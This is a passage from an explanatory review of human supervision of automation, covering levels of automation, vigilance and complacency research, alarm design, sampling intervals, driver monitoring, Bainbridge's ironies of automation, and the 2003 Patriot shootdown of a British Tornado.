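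Inagaki also gives an example that supports more automation in the last stage. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, in Colombia, when an alarm warned the pilots that they were about to hit high ground. They started an emergency climb but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft and reduce its lift. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if the aircraft had retracted the brakes automatically when the pilots applied full thrust, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once. The automation would have acted without the pilots' approval, but in support of their decision to climb.

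### Weighing the errors

A designer needs more than the levels and stages to choose an arrangement. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a calculation for one type of task, detecting a failure. The person or machine doing this can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. For both the person and the machine, the designer multiplies the probability of each error by the loss it would cause, adds the results, and gives the task to whichever has the lower total.

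Suppose that a missed failure costs 10 and a false alarm costs 2, in any convenient unit. The machine never raises a false alarm, but misses a failure in 2% of cases. The person never misses a failure, but raises a false alarm in 5% of cases. The expected cost per case is:

machine: 0.02 × 10 = 0.20

person: 0.05 × 2 = 0.10

The person makes more errors than the machine, but the person's errors cost half as much in total, so the designer should keep the person. If engineers improve the machine until it errs in 0.5% of cases, its expected cost falls to 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, and the designer should automate. The expected costs are equal when the machine errs in 1% of cases.

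In practice, both parties make both kinds of error, and it matters how often failures occur. If *p* is the probability that there is a failure, *m* the probability of missing it when it is there, and *f* the probability of a false alarm when it is not, then:

expected cost = *p* × *m* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a machine misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases, while a person misses 10% of failures but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal cases. A miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 10.

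| How often failures occur | Expected cost, machine | Expected cost, person | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | Person |
| 1 case in 100 | 0.30 | 1.01 | Machine |

The abilities of the person and the machine are the same in both rows, but the better choice changes because the equipment fails more often in one than in the other. When failures are rare, nearly all the harm from the machine's errors comes from false alarms. When failures are more common, the person's misses matter more. The 1951 list ranks abilities but leaves out how often a job requires them.

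This calculation requires probabilities specific to the situation, and the data for them mostly do not exist. Sheridan said the same of the data needed to use Fitts's list. An average can hide a rare error that nobody would accept, which is one reason Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected cost. The calculation also assumes that the person's error rate will stay the same after the machine arrives.

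### What the levels leave out

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that designers cannot move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. Critics call the opposite belief the substitution myth. Automation gives people new tasks and new ways to make mistakes, so Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make the machine a good team player instead of asking "who does what".

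Infusion pumps show how automation changes a person's work and the errors they can make. A nurse without a pump adjusts a clamp and counts the drops. A pump controls the flow far more steadily, but somebody has to program it, respond to its alarms and notice when its settings are wrong. A nurse can also type 50 instead of 5.0 and set ten times the intended dose, an error that nobody can make in the same way with a clamp. Someone who compared only how steadily the nurse and the pump deliver a drug would not predict this error.

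Fitts and colleagues had already noticed such effects. They observed that automatic equipment still needs people to maintain and calibrate it, and that mistakes in this work can have the same consequences as an operator's. They also found that new flight-tracking boards in control centres stood where the assistant could not see what the controller was doing, so the assistant could no longer help with much of the work or learn the job by watching. The aviation authority faced having to open special schools for controllers. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise acknowledge that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and give this as a reason for choosing the level of automation carefully.

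The assistant's problem is an example of interdependence, a term Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) use in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* for the ways in which each party's work relies on the other's or could benefit from it. They argue that the levels hide this interdependence. Level 5 requires the nurse to approve a dose, but the scale does not specify what the nurse needs to approve it sensibly, such as the recent readings and the computer's reasons and confidence. Nor does it cover what the computer needs from the nurse, who may know that the patient has just sat up or that a sensor has come loose. Two level 5 pumps could differ in all these respects, and one might be much safer than the other.

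Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a ladder. If a computer leaves out an option that the person has no other way to know about, it has already made much of the decision, even though working out the options appears to give it less power than choosing between them. A machine can also be highly autonomous in one sense and hardly at all in another. The level 5 pump can do the whole job without help but cannot start until somebody lets it. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. For example, a car that can follow an empty road but cannot cope with traffic is fully autonomous at following empty roads.

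Their most practical objection is that the levels give designers little guidance. Suppose a designer is thinking of moving the pump from level 5 to level 6. The designer can use the scale to name the change, but not to predict how it will affect the nurse and the patient. According to Johnson and colleagues, the designer can only build and try each version, then compare them. They propose coactive design instead, which starts from what each party needs from the other. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, also criticise the lack of guidance on applying the levels to different settings. They add that a fixed allocation can fail after even a small change in the surroundings, unless the operator realises in time that the machine no longer suits the conditions.

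The four stages do not fully solve this problem. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions are often wrong in practice. One of these disputed predictions concerns how higher automation affects a person's ability to take over.

De Winter and Dodou reply that engineers cannot use the critics' own theories to decide whether to automate a given function, and that the theories are too loose to test. This is a fair point against Dekker and Woods, because an engineer who builds a pump has to decide whether it will change the dose by itself, and so cannot avoid the question of who does what. It is weaker against Johnson and colleagues, who ask the engineer to list what the person and the machine will need from each other under each design. For the level 6 pump, the list would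 include a way for the nurse to hear the warning from another room. The engineer would still have to decide whether the pump should act alone, but would know from the list what had to be in place first.

Sheridan answers that both critics and designers have made too much of the scale. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected", and later described them as a rough way to think about machines and human roles, never meant as a guideline. The original table supports this, since its title limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one change of dose. Other researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan similarly remarked that many engineers had treated Fitts's list "as a kind of gospel".

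But this defence does not cover everything Sheridan wrote. Also in 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues presented the four-stage model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated". They recommended judging each candidate level of automation by its effects on human performance. That is sensible advice, but the guidance then comes from measuring human performance, and the level only labels the design being tested.

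### Grading AI agents by the user's role

Researchers have not given up on levels. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five for AI agents, and name each one after the part the user plays:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and either can take over parts of the task |
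| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and asks only when it is stuck or about to do something risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or stop it |

Suppose somebody wants an agent to arrange a trip. As an operator, they would choose the flights and ask the agent to look up prices. As a consultant, they would answer the agent's questions about budget and dates. As an approver, they might hear nothing until the agent was ready to pay, and as an observer, they would find the trip booked.

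Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers a single decision, and at level 5 the person approves the action. The newer scale covers a job of many steps, where an approver sees only some of the agent's actions. Somebody must decide in advance which actions are risky enough to need approval. If the agent decides this itself, it controls how much the user gets to decide, much as a computer does when it leaves an option off a list.

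Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can require a user to approve each payment made by a very capable agent, just as a hospital can run a pump at level 5 even if the pump could work alone. They also suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Naming the levels after the user's role addresses one of Johnson and colleagues' complaints, because it draws attention to what the person does. The names don't specify what an approver needs to see before agreeing to a payment, so the designer still has to work that out for each task.

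## Why human monitors miss failures

At the highest of Feng and colleagues' levels, the user only observes the AI agent and can stop it in time only by noticing that something has gone wrong. Pilots and control-room operators rely on the same ability. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that people make poor monitors, and British experiments had already measured how quickly their performance drops.

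### Hits, misses and false alarms

Monitoring is a detection task with four possible outcomes. Two are the errors that Sheridan and Parasuraman weighed, misses and false alarms. The other two are correct responses, reporting a real failure (a hit) and staying silent when nothing is wrong. The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because someone who reported a failure every few seconds would hardly ever miss one.

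Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to long watches in the early 1960s, separates two influences on the hit rate. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a failure from normal running. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they report one. Researchers can calculate both from the hit rate, *H*, and the false alarm rate, *F*:

sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

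criterion = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose a monitor starts a shift with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and later misses more failures. This could happen in two ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
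| Start of shift | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, if more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Later, if less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Greater caution about reporting failures and lower sensitivity to them each raise the share of missed failures from 16% to 31%. The cautious monitor can still tell a failure from normal running as well as before, and might improve if a manager made it clear that false alarms were acceptable. The less sensitive monitor needs a clearer display or a rest.

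### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for help, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book. The psychologist Norman Mackworth turned the task into a laboratory experiment and published it in 1948.

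In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the apparatus as a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. About one movement in 100 was therefore a signal. In laboratory studies since then, signals have typically made up 2% to 5% of events, and Grier and colleagues (2003) note that they may be even rarer in real work.

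Monitors' accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Other researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in a wide range of tasks. It is usually complete within 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried ways to prevent the decline. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. Another group had to listen for a telephone call during the watch. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after an hour, when the call came and they were encouraged to try harder. A third group watched a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts, and Noyes, in a short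 history of vigilance, adds that shorter watches and feedback helped, as did amphetamines for a while.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines during long periods of monitoring. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, traces the dispute to 1963, when one experiment found that monitors became more cautious and another found that they lost sensitivity. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity under most of the conditions tested. David Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many modern tasks are too easy to show the difference. If a participant raises almost no false alarms at the start, growing caution reduces the hits but has almost no false alarms to reduce, so calculated sensitivity falls even if the participant's actual sensitivity has not changed.

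Thomson's group asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For some participants, they mixed in words for other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. By comparing responses to these decoys and to real targets, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Critics replied that the group had ignored much of the earlier research, and the 2025 review makes the same criticism.

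The review also discusses a simpler explanation, that people stop paying attention. Someone who looks away or daydreams for part of the watch reports nothing during that time, so hits and false alarms both fall. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity.

In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980), Moray is careful about applying such results to control rooms, because participants in laboratory studies usually have little training, watch two or three unrelated variables and must follow the experimenter's method. An industrial operator has long training, chooses how to do the job, and can often infer one reading from another. However, Mackworth began his work because trained airmen were missing real submarines.

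### A fairly reliable machine and a busy person

Most participants in the clock test had only one thing to watch, whereas a supervisor usually has other work and a machine that catches most problems without help. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a study that reproduced this situation with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Across two experiments, 40 people each did four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

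For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either seven in eight or nine in sixteen. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose routine alternated detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose routine was constant. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes under automation.

In the second experiment, people only had to watch for malfunctions. They detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to track the target and manage the fuel. The researchers called this complacency. It is now commonly called automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable machine less than its failures warrant.

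Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which nobody would accept in an airliner. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about machines that fail once in several years. But many vigilance studies have found that rarer signals are harder to detect, so there is no reason to expect people to monitor a more reliable machine any better.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also discuss automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid did not tell them to. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who oversee AI systems can also miss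 inaccurate outputs.

In both Gulf wars, the US Army ran its Patriot air-defence missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, report that the system successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles, but also fired on friendly forces an "unacceptable number" of times because it misclassified what it was tracking. To prevent this, an operator would have had to spot a wrong classification among many correct ones before the system fired.

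### When most alarms are false

An alarm doesn't fully spare people the work of watching, because when failures are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a failure, and that an alarm catches 99% of failures but also sounds in 5% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 failures, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the 99,900 normal cases, which is 4,995 times. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

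In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are failures, *H* the alarm's hit rate and *F* its false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Anyone who answers every alarm makes about 50 wasted checks for each useful one, and each check interrupts other work. Answering is worthwhile only if ignoring a real failure would do more than about 51 times as much harm as making a check. A person may apply that reasoning to an alarm that usually signals something trivial, and then ignore it on the one occasion when the failure is serious.

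Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of automation "disuse" and give false alarms as a common cause. They say false alarms often happen because nobody considered how rare the failure was when setting the balance between false alarms and misses.

A designer who considers how people respond to alarms may prefer one that misses more failures. Suppose a less sensitive version catches 90% of failures but sounds in only 0.1% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases it gives 90 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. If people answer all of these alarms but only half of those from the more sensitive version, they deal with 90 failures instead of about 50. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method of comparing expected costs would not show this advantage if the designer assumed that people respond to both alarms equally.

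### How often to look

Without a trustworthy alarm, the supervisor has to check the machine from time to time. More frequent checks catch failures sooner but take more time from other work. A short calculation gives the best interval between checks.

Let each look cost *c*. Failures begin at random, at an average rate of *f* per minute, and each one costs *k* for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If the supervisor looks every *T* minutes, the looks cost *c*/*T* per minute. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average and costs *kT*/2. The total cost per minute is therefore:

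cost = *c*/*T* + *fkT*/2

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−*c*/*T*² + *fk*/2 = 0

*T* = √(2*c*/(*fk*))

Suppose that a look costs 1, the machine fails once in 1,000 minutes on average, and an unnoticed failure costs 20 a minute. The best interval is √(2 × 1 / (0.001 × 20)) = √100, or 10 minutes. Looking twice as often or half as often costs 25% more:

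| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking, per minute | Cost of failures, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If engineers make the machine fail a hundred times less often, the best interval between looks rises to 100 minutes. The total cost drops to a tenth, but a failure now goes unnoticed for 50 minutes on average instead of five. A supervisor who has made no mistake may therefore be very slow to discover that a highly reliable machine has failed. The formula also assumes that a look always reveals a failure, which research on vigilance gives reason to doubt.

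Sheridan modelled a related problem in 1970. As Moray describes the model, the supervisor monitors a quantity that drifts constantly, such as the temperature of a tank, and resets the controls after each look. A reading becomes less useful as the temperature drifts, but each look carries a penalty, so the best interval again balances that penalty against the loss from relying on old information.

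Sheridan's approach leads to the same square root if the temperature drifts at random, so that the expected squared error grows in proportion to the time since the last look, and if the loss is proportional to that squared error. The two models differ over long gaps between looks. If the temperature stays within a certain range, an old reading eventually no longer helps the supervisor estimate it, the loss stops growing, and a look that takes a lot of effort may never be worth taking. But the loss from an unnoticed failure keeps growing, so the supervisor must always look again at some point.

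People can learn to check displays about as often as they need to when the displays are always changing. In 1966 John Senders and colleagues had people watch four dials whose needles moved at different speeds. In theory, to follow a signal that varies at up to *W* cycles per second, an observer must read it 2*W* times per second. If a needle's fastest cycle takes ten seconds, the observer must read it every five seconds. Beginners might check the dials in turn, but after several hours of practice the observers looked at each dial about as often as the theory requires and were less and less aware of their eye movements.

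People do less well when each look carries a penalty. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports that people departed from the best strategy in a prediction task in several consistent ways. Moray expected rare events to cause the most trouble. An operator who checks a dial many times and never finds anything wrong may come to treat a rare failure as impossible and stop checking the dial.

Training might prevent this. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who practise with frequent signals later detect more, even after the signals become rare. Moray also suggested that a computer could log which readings operators call up on a screen and remind them of any they had neglected. But he warned that operators might come to rely on the reminders.

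### Complacency or sensible sampling

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove the monitor was complacent. Suppose ten minutes is the best interval between looks, and some failures are visible for only two minutes. A supervisor who looks every ten minutes will miss four out of five of these failures, and could catch the missed ones only by neglecting other work. To show complacency, an experimenter must establish how often a well-informed person would look, given the failure rate and the consequences of looking too rarely or too often, and then show, for example by tracking participants' eyes, that they look less often than this.

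The 1993 experiment falls short of that standard because its main result is a detection rate. Even so, the failure rate alone cannot easily explain the gap between 82% and 33%. Under the square-root formula, the best rate of looking is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. The constant routines missed 12.5% and 43.75% of malfunctions, and the variable routine missed the average of the two, about 28%. The best rates of looking in the constant and variable conditions therefore differ by only about 4% on average.

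In the participants' defence, one could argue that a change in reliability is a reason to look more often, since the person needs to find out how well the machine is working now. Someone whose machine stays equally reliable has less to learn from each look. Nobody can say how much looking would have been right unless the experimenter specifies how serious a missed malfunction is relative to a tracking error.

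Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tested for complacency by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applying the result to data from earlier research. The best strategy in their model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than other participants did, which is hard to call sensible sampling. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing trust in the machine should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the pattern did not fit complacency. It looks more like people slowly learning an unfamiliar job.

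The 1993 experiment shows that people with other work can miss most of a machine's failures, but it doesn't show whether they were at fault. If they were complacent, a manager could reasonably tell them to check more. If they were already dividing their time well, they could check more only by doing their other tasks worse, so the manager would have to give them less to do or accept that some failures will go unnoticed.

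### Keeping supervising drivers attentive

Some cars steer themselves and control their own speed but require the driver to watch the road and step in when necessary. In the sampling formula, the loss *k* is very large for these drivers because a failure at speed can kill somebody within seconds. They should therefore look almost continuously, however rare the failures are. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that perfect vigilance is impossible, which would mean that no driver can fully meet this requirement.

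Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, sorted the proposed remedies into six groups:

| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Have the driver do the driving, or automate it fully |
| Supervise for less time | Return control to the driver at intervals |
| Change how the role feels | Have the driver and the car steer together |
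| Train, select or reward drivers | Award points for good driving |
| Support the driver's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing |
| Use the surroundings | Relate information to the road and traffic |

In a survey of influential automation studies, about 70% or more recommended something from each of the last two groups, and fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervising role. These figures measure what researchers proposed, not what worked, and some of the evidence favours the less popular remedies.

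Victoria Banks and colleagues filmed people driving a Tesla on public roads with its Autopilot system on. They saw signs of complacency and too much trust, and argued that a person should either drive or have no part in driving. This would also rule out a system that prevents crashes when the driver is attentive, so a manufacturer would need to compare the system's safety with that of ordinary driving before abandoning it.

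A less drastic option is shared control, in which the car guides the driver with gentle forces on the steering wheel. People in a driving simulator steered more steadily and safely with this guidance. Because drivers keep steering, there is less need to persuade them to watch the task.

Supervising for less time has also shown promise. In a flight simulation, people monitored better after the computer had temporarily handed a task back to them. In another experiment, control switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder.

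The timing of the handover matters too. In a driving simulator, Natasha Merat and colleagues compared having the car return control after a fixed period with having it do so when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the predictable, fixed-period handovers. This is evidence against using driver monitoring to return control as soon as the car detects that the driver is inattentive.

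Cars more often respond to inattention with a prompt. Cabrall and colleagues examined systems from seven manufacturers around 2017 and found that most judged attention from the driver's use of the steering wheel. Only Cadillac's used a camera pointed at the driver. In a Tesla, the first warning was a message to hold the wheel. Part of the display began to pulse two seconds later, and beeps followed after 15 seconds. After 30 seconds, the car switched off automatic steering for the rest of the drive and gradually slowed. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 900 metres in 30 seconds.

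A steering sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, but the driver may be reading a phone held in the other. A camera can check where the driver is looking, which is a better sign of attention, although a driver can face the road and still be daydreaming. Like other alarms, prompts can be mostly false when the problem they detect is rare. Suppose a driver is inattentive at 5% of the moments when the car checks, and the car prompts the driver at 90% of those moments but also at 10% of the attentive ones. About two out of three prompts are then mistaken, and the driver may learn to tug the wheel without looking up.

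The case for training is weaker. One test-track study found that drivers responded more slowly to hazards when the car controlled its own speed, and its researchers suggested teaching drivers about the system's limits. Such training could correct false beliefs about what the car can do. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice does not eliminate complacency, so a driver who knows the limits may still miss the moment when the car reaches them. Even a driver who notices in time must still take over, perhaps with rusty skills and only a few seconds to understand the situation.

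## Why taking over from automation is hard

Any supervisor may have to do the machine's job when it fails, usually at short notice and in worse conditions than normal. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself makes people less able to do this.

### What the operator loses

Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes. The argument has five steps:

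1. Designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate every task they can.
2. They leave people the tasks that they could not work out how to automate, including what to do when something goes wrong.
3. To handle these tasks, an operator needs practised skills, a sound knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
4. People gain and keep all three by controlling the process themselves.
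5. Once a machine controls the process, the operator gradually loses them, or never gains them.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a job that only someone already in control could do well.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Without practice, experienced operators lose their sense of how far to move a control and when. They may then overcorrect and be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own actions. Bainbridge points out that someone who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

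Operators also forget knowledge they don't use, much as people forget a school subject after the exam. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for applying the knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Operators need time to build an up-to-date picture of the process. Some manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who rush to respond to an alarm have to act before they can build that picture.

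A machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak, and its controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open. After that the level falls, and the operator can no longer correct it with the valve. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect such unusual changes and to "fail obviously". Some versions of Fitts's list include gradual decline, rather than sudden collapse, as a strength of human performance, but a machine that fails gradually is harder to monitor.

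Operators may know they are losing their skills. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge thought monitoring without practice was one of the worst kinds of job, because it is boring but carries great responsibility.

The argument applies most strongly to reliable machines, because operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training. But the argument concerns how well people cope with each failure, not the total harm from failures. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, and each does three times as much harm because operators are out of practice, total harm still falls by 70%. A designer can accept all five steps of the argument and still automate, but cannot expect the operator to be an effective backup without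 spending on training.

### Slower after a failure

The out-of-the-loop problem is the slow or wrong response of a person who must take over a process that a machine has been running. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute it to the loss of situation awareness and manual skill. Hawley and colleagues group the difficulties of Patriot missile operators into the same two categories.

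Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the loss of awareness by having people choose routes for a car journey. An expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, helped them to different degrees. Some people worked alone and others received recommendations. In the more automated conditions, the program chose the route, and the person had to approve it, could veto it, or had no say. The program then failed, and people had to choose for themselves.

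In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Under full automation, they took in the basic information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone choosing a route has to compare distances and delays, but someone watching a program choose can see the same figures without comparing them.

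Skills have little time to fade in a short experiment, so these results suggest that losing awareness is enough to slow people down. A delay of a few seconds matters little when choosing a route but can be critical in a moving vehicle. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to take back control of a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 460 metres in 15 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40.

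A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes early flight experiments that gave conflicting results on whether being out of the loop makes people worse at spotting failures. In some, automatic control seemed to help pilots detect failures. But in a series of experiments over five years, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens consistently found that people were slower to detect a failure when they were only monitoring.

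Workload may explain part of the conflict. Bainbridge cites work by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which manual control gave better results with a single thing to control, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex simulated cockpit. Flying by hand gives a pilot direct evidence of how the aircraft responds, but an autopilot frees some of the pilot's attention, which may help more when there is a lot else to do.

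### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or covered a later stage, with stages running from acquiring information to carrying out an action. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and checked how closely the results followed the same order.

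Their measure was Kendall's tau, written τ. It compares every possible pair of conditions. If there are no ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs

Suppose an experiment has low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs. If people do worse after a failure at each step up, all three pairs are in the opposite order and τ is −1. If they do best with medium automation and worst with high, one pair is in the same order and two are in the opposite order, so τ is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. The averages across the experiments were:

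| Measure | Number of experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure. The results for workload and awareness are less certain because they were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the trade-off to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

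Onnasch's group found the sharpest trade-off where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A display that predicts the positions of nearby aircraft leaves the pilot to choose a manoeuvre, whereas a system that announces "climb" has already chosen one. People who choose for themselves have to keep track of the situation, which helps if the machine stops working. In the six experiments that spanned this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure.

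The second figure is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, another member of the group, had worked on both. Another experiment in the pool points to a different boundary. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people recovered less well from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions, but that situation awareness was higher when the machine made the choices. A designer therefore has some reason to expect trouble when automation reaches the later stages, but not enough evidence to say exactly where that trouble starts.

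Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for a trade-off between the benefits of automation and operators' ability to handle failures. They tested expert crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station, where software guided the crews through their procedures with varying degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their scores on a measure of situation awareness.

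Wickens and colleagues raised several objections. The simulated failure was a plant fault, a valve that did not close. The software kept working, so the operators never had to manage without its help. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their sceptical conclusion in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

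The objection about the valve is the most damaging. The simulator study gives some evidence that automated guidance need not make experts worse at handling a plant fault, but it cannot show how they would cope if the guidance failed. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex work is ambiguous.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what the battery's crew could see.

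An air-defence crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The missing reply was not the independent confirmation of the symbol that it seemed to be, because the Patriot computer already used the lack of a reply, along with the object's flight path, to identify hostile missiles. To find out that the computer was wrong, the crew needed information from another source, and they had very little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the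 crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Several causes had nothing to do with how well the crew supervised the machine:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification systems it could have used.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen did not know.
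- The planners who set the aircraft's route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

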